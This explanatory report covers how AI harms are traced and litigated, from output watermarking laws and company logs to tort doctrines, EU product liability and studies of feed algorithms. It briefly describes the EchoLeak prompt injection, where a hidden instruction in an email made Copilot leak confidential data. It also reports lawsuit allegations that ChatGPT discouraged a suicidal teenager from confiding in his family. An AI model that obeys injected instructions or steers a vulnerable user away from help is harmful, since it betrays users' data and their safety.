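Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their outputs so that software can detect them as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest.

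The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) explains that these qualifications matter for text because no strong watermark can withstand an attacker who keeps adapting, and ordinary edits also weaken the evidence. The paper proposes that providers certify a detector's performance in advance, sign each of its reports and recalibrate it after release.

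A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, the code's main measures are signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks, and a register or log of outputs is optional. The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026. Companies that don't sign must show the authorities that their own measures are adequate.

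The code also commits its signatories to provide detection, but Nemecek and colleagues note that the signatories have no shared detector. An investigator with an anonymous text may therefore have to ask each company in turn. Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to selected organisations, including regulators, law enforcement, journalists and researchers. A scam victim would have to persuade one of these organisations to run the check.

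California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and audio, but not text. It applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026. As Wang and colleagues mention, these providers must offer the public a detection tool. They must also embed a hidden mark that, where feasible and reasonable, gives the provider's name and the system's name and version number.

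That last requirement makes California's law more useful for tracing. A mark that satisfies the EU rule may establish only the second link in the chain, that AI was involved. A mark that satisfies California's law could also establish the third, which system the person used. It could help establish the fourth, which version ran, depending on how precisely the company numbers its versions.

Neither law solves the problem of open-weight models. The software that runs a model usually adds the watermark, and someone who runs the model at home can skip that step. Wang and colleagues note that marking requires control over the model or how it generates outputs, and that marks can't trace models released without them. People can also keep using copies they downloaded before the laws took effect. Marking will therefore work best on the outputs of ordinary users of large commercial services, which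 are already the easiest to trace through company records.

### What investigators need from a company

Company records can show much more than a watermark. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness, which the researchers called EchoLeak. The product was known, but Ezell and colleagues found that public information did not explain why Copilot had followed the email's hidden instructions. The model may have failed to distinguish them from the user's own, or distinguished them and followed them anyway, and these two failures may need different fixes.

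Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of information that would help to explain such an incident:

- Activity logs record the user's request, the system prompt, any outside material such as emails or web pages, the model's written reasoning, and its outputs and actions. They should cover the filters and other software around the model as well.
- System documentation identifies the exact versions of the model and system, how the developer trained and tested them, and what changed with each update.
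- Information about tools describes the programs and accounts the system could use, what it did with them, and any errors they returned.

In the EchoLeak case, the activity logs would show what the email contained and how the model responded. The model's written reasoning might show whether it had identified where the instructions came from, although this reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. The change logs would show how Microsoft's defences worked before and after the fix.

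Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report name the exact model and system version. This lets investigators group incidents that involve the same system, which the editors of public databases often can't do. The company could keep sensitive material, such as users' prompts, and share it with investigators on request. To reproduce a failure, investigators may also need access to the old version, with the same settings and surrounding software.

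These records are strongest as evidence of what a system did. A log entry that matches a harmful output, with a time and a version number, can establish the third and fourth links in the chain. A missing entry is weaker evidence, because the log may be incomplete. The company also wrote the log, so outsiders have to trust it or find an independent way to check it. Courts can order a company to hand over its logs, but only if the logs still exist.

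### When the product changes but its name doesn't

A user can't always tell that a product has changed. Desyatirikov's watermark study incidentally recorded an example. In September 2026, before Anthropic listed Claude Sonnet 5 as watermarked, Desyatirikov repeatedly asked it to write out a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. Changing the number's last digit shifted the average share of the most popular fruit by up to 12 percentage points. In November, after Anthropic added the watermark, the same prompts, sent to a model with the same name, produced a shift of up to 47 points.

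The planned statistical test for Sonnet 5 was inconclusive, but the new pattern closely resembled those of other marked Claude models. Anthropic had disclosed the marking on its support page. The trained network may not have changed, because this kind of watermark affects only how the system picks each word. Still, an investigator could not have learned from the model's name alone that the September and November outputs came from different configurations.

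The same test found almost no change in Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had also begun to mark, so outside tests can miss a real change. A dated change log from the company would be simpler and more reliable if it covered the system prompt, filters and settings as well as the model.

A company that rents out an open-weight model could save money by replacing the model it advertises with a smaller or compressed one. A tester can check for this by sending the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the answers. A single answer proves little because models choose words partly at random, but a consistent difference across many answers is good evidence that something has changed.

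Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used this approach in *Model Equality Testing* to test 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models. In summer 2024, 11 of them gave measurably different answers from the models Meta had published. An advertised model name may therefore not be enough to reproduce an incident. Compression or different settings could explain the differences, so they don't prove that the operators deceived anyone.

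Such tests work less well for closed models, because outsiders have no trusted copy to compare against. They also show only how the service behaves on the day of the test, so an investigator needs answers that someone saved at the time of the harm. A regulator or research group could collect these by sending the same prompts to major services every week and storing the answers.

### How long to keep the logs

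The longer a company keeps its logs, the more delayed harms it can investigate, but the more private information it holds. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work, so a stolen log could cause serious harm. Removing names doesn't fully solve this. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have shown people can sometimes be identified from supposedly anonymous data.

According to Ezell and colleagues, as of May 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for the companies to store nothing except what the law required. Thirty days may be long enough to trace a fraudulent purchase that the victim notices at once, but it is too short for a harm that builds up over months.

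Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that the company extends when an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer storage where serious harm is more likely, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. This is a sensible compromise for harms that somebody reports quickly. It helps less with diffuse harms, which may go unnoticed until the default period has ended.

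Companies could avoid much of the conflict with privacy by treating version records separately from conversations. A list of model versions, system prompts and release dates need not contain any personal information, so a company could keep it for decades. It could also keep the time and model version of each reply, along with a *hash*, a short code computed from the text. A user who had saved the conversation could then show that a particular version wrote the reply, even after the company had deleted its own copy. This would work only if the user's copy was exact, and it would not fully solve the privacy problem, because the remaining record could still reveal when someone used the service.

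### Finding the fault among several models

When a product uses several models, each with its own task, even complete logs may not show which one went wrong. For example, a company might use one model to read invoices, a second to approve them and a third to send payments, and the system might pay a supplier €50,000 for a €500 invoice.

With a log, an investigator can carry out the but-for test, which nobody could do in the grandmother's case. The investigator replays the run and changes one step at a time, repeating each replay many times because the models' outputs vary. Suppose the system overpays in 18 of 20 replays when nothing is changed, in 17 of 20 when the investigator corrects the approval step, and in only one of 20 when the investigator corrects the output of the model that reads invoices. The fault is then probably in the reading step.

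For the replay to be reliable, the records must let the investigator use the same model versions and reproduce what the tools returned at the time. If a web page or bank balance has changed, the replay may fail for a new reason. Sidhu and colleagues warn that agents' memory systems may not preserve enough information to trace an incident.

Reading a log takes less work than replaying the run, and researchers have tested whether models can find the cause of a failure this way. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built an early benchmark from logs of failed tasks in 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time.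 These results come from models available in early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The benchmark assumes that each failure has one decisive error, which isn't always true. In the invoice example, suppose that the first model reports amounts in cents and the third expects euros, each following its own instructions. The third model receives the number 50,000 and pays €50,000. Changing either model's instructions would have prevented the overpayment, so both pass the but-for test, but neither model made a mistake. The fault is that nobody specified the unit for amounts passed between them. The company could fix this without deciding which model to blame, and the same fix would work if it replaced both models.

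Replays can also make faulty components look harmless. If two models each make an error large enough to cause the overpayment, it still happens when only one is corrected. The investigator has to correct both at once to see their effect, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the system. Ten components have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three. If the components belong to different companies, each company may hold only its own part of the log, and none can replay the whole run without the others.

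## How do courts decide when the cause or the defendant is uncertain?

A judge hearing the invoice example would have to decide it even if nobody could replay the run. When evidence is missing, the person who sues (the *claimant*) normally loses. Since the 1940s courts have made several exceptions, mostly in cases about careless hunters, drugs and asbestos. Some of these exceptions could help people harmed by AI, but nearly all require the claimant to name at least one company.

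### What a claimant normally has to prove

In a civil case, a claimant usually has to prove that she suffered a loss the law recognises, that the defendant acted wrongly or sold a defective product, and that the wrong or defect caused her loss. She must show that each of these is more likely than not. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips of the UK Supreme Court acknowledged that under this standard some defendants pay for damage they did not cause, and others do not pay for damage they did cause.

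His judgment describes a 1987 case in which a 13-year-old boy fell out of a tree and injured his hip. A hospital negligently missed the injury for five days, and he became permanently disabled. According to the medical evidence, there was a 75 per cent chance that the fall alone had made the disability inevitable and a 25 per cent chance that the delay was critical. The trial judge held that the hospital had deprived him of a 25 per cent chance of recovery. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed and held that he had failed to prove causation. The judges found that he would more likely than not have been disabled anyway, and they treated that finding as a fact.

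The boy knew who had treated him but could not prove that the hospital's mistake made a difference. The grandmother who paid the fake grandson can explain why she sent the money, but she can't name the company whose software copied the voice. Courts have developed different rules for these two situations.

### Two hunters and one pellet

The best-known case about an unidentified wrongdoer is *Summers v. Tice* (Supreme Court of California, 1948). Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men when both carelessly fired at a bird in his direction. A pellet hit him in the eye. Both men were using the same size of shot, so the trial court could not tell whose pellet it was.

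Each hunter was 50 per cent likely to have fired the shot that injured Summers. That falls just short of more likely than not, so Summers would normally have lost against both. The court instead required each hunter "to absolve himself if he can". Neither could, so each was liable for all the damage. The court reasoned that both men had wronged Summers, and that he should not go without compensation just because there were two of them.

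The judges relied partly on an earlier case about a patient who was injured while unconscious during surgery. He could not say which member of staff had hurt him, so the court expected the staff to explain what had happened. The companies in the invoice example are in a similar position if each has part of the log and the customer has none.

The rule could also help a patient who received the wrong dose because a transcription program misheard her doctor. Suppose the hospital used programs from two companies, both had carelessly released a product that invented doses, and the hospital did not record which one it used that day. The patient could sue both. The grandmother could not use the rule because she can't name a small group of companies that is certain to include the one responsible.

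### Liability by market share

The same court, the Supreme Court of California, faced a much longer list of possible defendants in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Between 1941 and 1971, companies sold a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but not until at least 10 or 12 years later. Judith Sindell, who had a malignant tumour removed from her bladder, alleged that DES had caused it. About 200 companies had made the drug, and pharmacists often supplied whichever brand they had in stock. By the time she sued, neither she nor the companies could establish which one had made the pills her mother took.

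The court would not apply the hunters' rule as it stood, because the appeal involved only five companies and the right one might not be among them. It also refused to hold the whole industry jointly responsible. The companies had relied on each other's tests, but Sindell had not alleged a common plan to test the drug badly. The judges then created a new rule, which works in three steps:

1. The claimant sues companies that together sold a "substantial" share of the drug her mother might have taken.
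2. Each company can escape by proving that it could not have made the pills. One had already done so by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.
3. Each remaining company pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the market.

The majority thought that negligent companies rather than an innocent patient should bear the cost. The companies had also contributed to the lack of evidence by selling a drug whose effects took years to appear, and they could insure against the cost.

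Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that a company with a small share would have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the claimant's illness. They also complained that the majority had not said how large a "substantial" share must be. The Supreme Court of California partly answered this in 1985, when it held that 10 per cent of sales was not enough. Three years later it decided that each company owes only its own share of the damages, so the claimant can't recover the shares of companies she can't sue.

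### Three voice-cloning companies

To see how the rule might work for AI, suppose that criminals use cloned voices to take $40,000 from each of 1,000 people, and none of the victims can identify the software. Companies A, B and C have 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the market for voice cloning, and people running open-weight models on their own computers account for the other 10 per cent. A court has found all three companies negligent for doing too little to check that speakers had agreed to the copying.

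If the grandmother is one of the victims, A pays her $20,000, B pays $12,000 and C pays $4,000. She bears the remaining $4,000 herself. At least two of the three companies are paying for a fraud they had nothing to do with. Over all 1,000 cases, however, each company pays about as much as the frauds committed with its software cost the victims, if criminals choose software in the same proportions as everyone else. Criminals would then have used A's software in about 500 of the frauds, which cost the victims $20 million, and A would pay $20 million.

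That result depends on the products being equally risky. The makers of DES used an identical formula, but AI companies can build very different safeguards. Suppose that A's consent check, though flawed, stops most criminals, while B's stops hardly any. The totals might then look like this:

| Source of the cloned voice | Share of the market | Amount it pays | Share of the frauds | Losses it contributed to |
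|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50% | $20 million | 10% | $4 million |
| Company B | 30% | $12 million | 60% | $24 million |
| Company C | 10% | $4 million | 10% | $4 million |
| Privately run models | 10% | Nothing | 20% | $8 million |

A now pays five times as much as it should, and B pays half as much as it should. If A improves its check and the criminals move to B, A's bill does not fall. Companies therefore have less reason to make their products safer under this rule than under one that charged each company for its own frauds. A court could use the shares in the fourth column instead, but only if investigators had traced a representative sample of the cases.

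It isn't obvious how to measure the second column either. A company's share could mean its share of customers, revenue or minutes of audio, and these may differ widely. In *Sindell*, the court counted only the DES sold to prevent miscarriages. The equivalent here might be the number of voices people copied without permission using each company's model, which the companies may not know. The shares can also change within months, and nobody has sales figures for models that people run at home.

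New York's highest court rejected a similar claim against handgun manufacturers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). It pointed out that guns are not interchangeable and that the manufacturers had not all marketed them the same way. Voice-cloning companies could make the same arguments, and they too would be facing claims over what criminals did with their products.

A closer parallel to DES is a group of websites that all sell access to the same open-weight model. Even then, their products may not be identical, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin found with services offering Meta's Llama models.

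### When several employers raised the same risk

Asbestos cases led British judges to relax the rules in another way. The House of Lords' *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002) concerned three men with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes. One of them, Matthews, had worked for two companies. Both admitted that they had exposed him to asbestos dust in breach of their duty and that asbestos had caused his illness. The Court of Appeal still rejected his claim, because a single fibre might be enough to start the disease and he could not prove which company's factory it came from.

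The House of Lords reversed the decision, holding that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk of the disease. Lord Bingham accepted that this could be unjust to an employer that had not caused the illness, but thought it would be much more unjust to leave the victims without compensation.

Lord Bingham applied the exception only where the claimant could effectively rule out every cause except asbestos at work. He contrasted this with the case of a premature baby who went blind after staff negligently gave him too much oxygen. Four other conditions could have caused the blindness, and the staff's mistake was no evidence of which possible cause was responsible.

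Most claims about chatbots and mental illness resemble the baby's case. A psychotic episode can follow drug use or lack of sleep, or occur in someone with a family history of psychosis. A patient who had confided in two companies' chatbots would be in Matthews's position only if she could show that one or both had made her ill.

Relaxing the rule also raised the question of how much each employer should pay. In 2006 the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, because many former employers no longer existed and victims would have lost those employers' shares of the compensation. Any employer that had unlawfully added a material amount of risk now had to pay the full compensation.

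*Sienkiewicz* shows how far this special rule can go. Enid Costello had worked at a factory in Cheshire for 18 years, mostly away from the dustiest areas. The trial judge found that asbestos in the ordinary environment gave her a risk of 24 cases per million, and that her work raised it to 28.39. The formula used for the chatbot patients gives only about a 15 per cent chance that the factory caused her illness. The employer still lost in the Court of Appeal, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed its appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sienkiewicz v Greif*. A chatbot patient for whom the same formula gives 23 per cent would have a higher probability of causation but no such rule to rely on.

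### Doubling the risk

For other illnesses, English courts have sometimes accepted the argument that a relative risk above 2 makes causation more likely than not. The UK Supreme Court traces the argument to a 2002 case about contraceptive pills. Both sides agreed that the women suing had to show that the pills at least doubled the risk of blood clots compared with older pills. The judge found that the risk was about 1.7 times as high, and the women lost. In 2007, a dye worker who had smoked won a claim for bladder cancer because expert evidence showed that chemicals at work had more than doubled the risk from smoking.

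The threshold produces strange results. In a 1973 case, Lord Salmon imagined workers who had a 52 per cent risk of a skin disease even with proper washing facilities, and a 90 per cent risk without them. An employer that failed to provide the facilities would make 38 more workers ill in every 100, yet owe them nothing. Lord Salmon thought this could not be the law. Lord Phillips was less troubled, and replied that the ordinary standard of proof is "inherently capable of producing capricious results".

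A chatbot company would face the same sudden jump, so a small change in a study's estimate could decide the outcome of every claim. With a relative risk of 1.3, the company in the earlier example caused 300 illnesses and would pay for none. If the relative risk were 2.1, the company would have caused 1,100 of the 2,100 cases among its users, and it could have to pay for all 2,100.

### The "substantial factor" test

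The but-for test can fail when more than one cause was enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the person who started each fire can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway. American courts have long avoided this result by asking whether each person's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. *Summers v. Tice* quotes the version in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under that version, if two forces are at work and each would have been enough to cause the harm, a jury may find that the one caused by negligence was a substantial factor.

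In the invoice example, the test would help if models from two companies had each made an error large enough to cause the overpayment by itself, because neither company could avoid liability by pointing to the other's error.

The substantial factor test is less helpful to a claimant who can't show that the defendant's conduct had any effect. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases, the instruction adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the but-for test still applies unless several causes were each sufficient to produce the harm.

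### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has changed the rules on evidence through legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly covers software, including AI systems and cloud services. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, points out that a manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to provide a security update, as long as it controls the software. A developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that the first version was safe.

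Suppose that a diabetic woman falls into a coma after an AI app recommends too much insulin. The directive could help her in four ways:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose what it has, such as logs and test results. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the court can also require the developer to present this evidence in an understandable form.
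2. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective.
3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her coma if a coma is the kind of harm that such a defect typically causes.
4. If the technology is so complex that she would still have excessive difficulty proving her case, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. She must show that what she wants the court to presume is likely.

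The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that she ignored the app and took a different dose.

The directive also covers medically recognised psychological injury, so a chatbot patient could use it. But a 23 per cent probability would probably not make the causal link "likely", so she would need evidence more specific to her, such as the transcript of her conversations. Parties may also dispute what "likely" means. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulty, and courts may have to decide whether EU law allows that.

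The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company still has. Some claims for injuries that appear slowly can be brought up to 25 years after the product went on sale, but a company that deletes conversations after 30 days would have little left to disclose.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Januschewsky thinks a free tool on a company's website would still be covered, but isn't certain. Someone who substantially alters another company's product and puts it back on the market can become liable as its manufacturer, and for a fine-tuned model that person may be an anonymous hobbyist.

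The directive generally covers lost money only if the loss results from an injury or from damage to property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money. The grandmother could not use the directive to recover her savings even if she lived in Europe and knew which website the caller had used. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening model would have the same problem.

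### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies only to products that go on sale or into service from that date, so it won't help people harmed by earlier products. Courts may have to decide how the date applies to a chatbot that its developer keeps updating.

By August 2026, Reed Smith had found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting the directive. Twelve countries had draft laws, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. At least four countries are ready, and several others will probably miss the deadline. A claimant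 in a late country may have to rely on the old national law, because a directive does not normally create duties for private companies until a country adopts it.

A second proposal would have covered some of the claims that the directive leaves out. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

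Some politicians want it back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament that October. Socialist and Green members argued that AI companies should be liable for harm just as the makers of other products are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. That is a weak answer to someone who has been injured, because the AI Act regulates companies but does not give victims compensation.

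### Why a presumption needs a defendant

None of these presumptions would help the grandmother work out whom to sue. A court can presume that a particular company's product caused her loss, but she has to name the company first. She can't obtain a disclosure order either, because the court would have nobody to send it to. The withdrawn proposal had the same limit, since it would have connected a known defendant's fault to an AI system's output.

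If the manufacturer is outside the EU or hard to find, the new directive may let a claimant sue the importer instead, or a distributor that fails to name its supplier within a month. This helps someone who bought an app from an online shop and can't find its developer. Victims of anonymous deepfakes and voice fraud usually never chose the product and don't know its name, in which case the directive's alternatives don't help them.

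She could try to sue every voice-cloning company she can find. But she would have to prove which one was involved unless the court applied a rule like the one in *Sindell*, and even then she would need evidence that each company had done something wrong. Suing a dozen companies could also cost more than the $40,000 she lost.

### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

In the chatbot death cases, the families know which company to sue and often have records of the conversations. In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III killed himself in Florida after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She alleged that the app had drawn her son into an intense emotional relationship and lacked adequate protection for children.

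In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. These rulings allowed Garcia to try to prove her case, but did not establish that the app had caused the death. According to court filings in January 2026, Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle with her and several other families. The companies did not publish the terms, and no jury decided causation.

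In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide that April. The complaint identifies the model as GPT-4o and quotes at length from Adam's conversations with it. It alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

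OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that he had been at risk for years before he used the product, that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Neither side disputes which system he was using, but they disagree about whether he would have lived if it had behaved differently. The same kind of dispute arises in the lawsuits over social media feeds.

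A complete transcript can help with that question by showing whether his plans became more definite after particular replies and whether he acted on what the chatbot told him. But a jury would also need evidence from his doctors, family and friends to judge what he would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversation or if he had never opened an account.

The jury would also have to decide which hypothetical to compare with what happened. His parents could argue that a reasonable safeguard, such as ending conversations about suicide, would probably have saved him. They don't need to prove that he would have survived in a world without chatbots. Under the substantial factor test, his earlier illness would not defeat the claim if the chatbot's replies had made a real difference.

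Another obstacle is that American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's negligence and the death. Courts make exceptions, for instance when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot company can have such a duty to its users.

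### Should claimants have to prove less?

The best argument for easing the burden of proof is that AI companies usually control the evidence. They choose what to log, how long to keep it and whether to record the model version. If a company can win because its records are poor, it has less reason to keep good ones. Companies are also better placed than users to find defects and to insure against the cost of injuries, as the majority in *Sindell* argued about drug manufacturers.

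However, a presumption doesn't improve the evidence. The dissenting judges in *Sindell* warned that shifting the burden would guarantee victory for claimants, because the companies could no more disprove causation than the patients could prove it. Similarly, if a court presumed that a chatbot had caused each of the 1,300 psychotic episodes in the earlier example, the company could rarely show which 1,000 would have happened anyway. It might respond by making the chatbot refuse to talk to anyone in distress, including people the chatbot would have helped.

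This objection is much weaker when the company has records that could settle the matter. A presumption that applies only after a company withholds evidence, like the second step in the insulin example, gives the company a reason to produce the logs and puts little burden on an innocent one. The fourth step is riskier because it can apply when the cause is still unclear after the company has disclosed everything.

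Courts could also award damages in proportion to the probability of causation, as the House of Lords briefly did for mesothelioma. Each of the 1,300 patients would then receive about 23 per cent of full compensation. The company would pay the equivalent of 300 full awards, which matches the harm it caused, and its liability would not jump when the relative risk passed 2. But the 300 people it made ill would each go uncompensated for more than three quarters of their losses, while the other 1,000 would receive money for illnesses it did not cause. The total would be right only if the estimate of the relative risk was right, and confounding might make that estimate far too high.

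*Compensation funds* avoid the need to find a defendant. Since 2014, a British scheme funded by a levy on insurers has paid people with mesothelioma who can't trace the employer that exposed them or its insurer. The United States has a similar programme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose. It presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. The EU directive allows countries to use or create such schemes for victims who can't find anyone liable, preferably without public money.

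A compensation fund pays victims faster than a lawsuit would and doesn't require them to accuse a particular company. But if every AI company contributes at the same rate, careless companies pay no more than careful ones. Charging more for riskier products would give companies a better incentive to be careful, although the fund would then need some of the same information about the sources of harm that victims lack.

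The fund would also have to decide who qualifies. For mesothelioma this is fairly simple, because asbestos causes nearly all cases. Psychosis has no single cause like that, and a fund for AI voice fraud would have to establish that the caller had used AI. British banks avoid that problem by covering the fraud whether or not it involved AI. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. A British grandmother could recover her money under these rules whether the voice came from a commercial model, a private copy or a human impersonator.

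## How has harm from recommendation algorithms been tested and tried in court?

Unlike the grandmother, who can't sue because she doesn't know which company to name, a teenager who says that Instagram made her ill can name the app, its owner and the years she used it. The harm may still be harder to trace than most, because it may come from thousands of small decisions by a *recommendation algorithm*, the software that chooses which posts or videos each person sees and in what order. Researchers have tested these algorithms in large experiments, with mixed results. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury nevertheless held two companies responsible for harming one young woman, without identifying a specific model or harmful post.

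### How software builds a feed

Twitter, now called X, published much of its code in 2023. Its software built each user's feed in three steps:

1. It collected about 1,500 posts that might interest the user, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed.
2. A model predicted how likely the user was to like each post, reply to it, report it and so on.
3. The software multiplied each probability by a fixed weight, added up the results and put the posts with the highest scores near the top.

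A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. Leaving out the other terms, a post's score was:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply)

Suppose a user has a 30 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it. The photo scores about 0.18. A political insult that she has a 10 per cent chance of liking and a 2 per cent chance of replying to scores 0.32, so it appears higher. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding to promote insults.

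Twitter continuously retrained its recommendation model on people's latest behaviour, so many versions of it selected the posts a person saw over a year. Each user also saw a different feed, partly because of their own choices. If a girl who is unhappy with her body lingers on dieting videos, the software will probably show her more of them. An investigator has to separate what she was looking for from what the algorithm added. Even a complete record of her feed would not show what she would have watched, or how she would have felt, if the software had worked differently.

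### Switching off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by giving similar groups of people different feeds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part.

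People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, although Facebook users saw fewer uncivil ones. Their political knowledge and hostility to the other party did not change measurably. In a related experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes.

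These experiments are strong because they assigned feeds at random. But they tested whether changing the feed for three months altered the views of adults who had already used the platform for years, and could not measure the effect of those earlier years. Everyone outside the experiments kept the ranked feed, so participants still saw posts by friends who were reacting to it.

The experiment may have compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. Michael Wagner, an academic the project appointed to observe it, described the project's independence as "by permission" because Meta controlled the data and the platform.

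### Switching it on at X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports a different result, partly because the experiment tested switching feeds in both directions. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks.

Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on several current issues. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise policy issues that Republicans emphasised. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither group changed its party or its hostility to the other side.

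The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the researchers switched it off. This may help explain why the Meta experiments found so little, because removing an algorithm won't necessarily reverse its effects if it has already changed what a person chooses to follow. The but-for test calls for similar caution, since what would happen if the algorithm stopped today can differ from what would have happened if the person had never had it.

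In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested how the order of posts on X affects users, without the platform's cooperation. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, it moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

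That experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel, but not that X's own algorithm made anyone more hostile, because the volunteers' feeds followed the researchers' rules. The X study by Gauthier and colleagues did test the company's algorithm, but only as it worked in 2023, so a court that wanted to know about the 2026 feed would need a new experiment.

### Separating YouTube's choices from its viewers'

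Researchers who can't change a company's algorithm can test it with automated accounts. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 of these accounts, each of which watched videos with a particular political slant and then followed YouTube's suggestions. The suggested videos did not become much more extreme. The share from conspiracy channels and others that the researchers classed as problematic grew but never exceeded 2.5 per cent. Over a third of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

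These accounts clicked on whatever the software suggested, which people don't do. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) addressed this with "counterfactual bots". Several automated accounts first replayed the same real person's viewing history, so YouTube had the same information about each. One then kept watching what the person had actually watched, while the others chose only from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. If the first account ended up with more partisan videos, the difference came from the person's choices rather than the recommendations.

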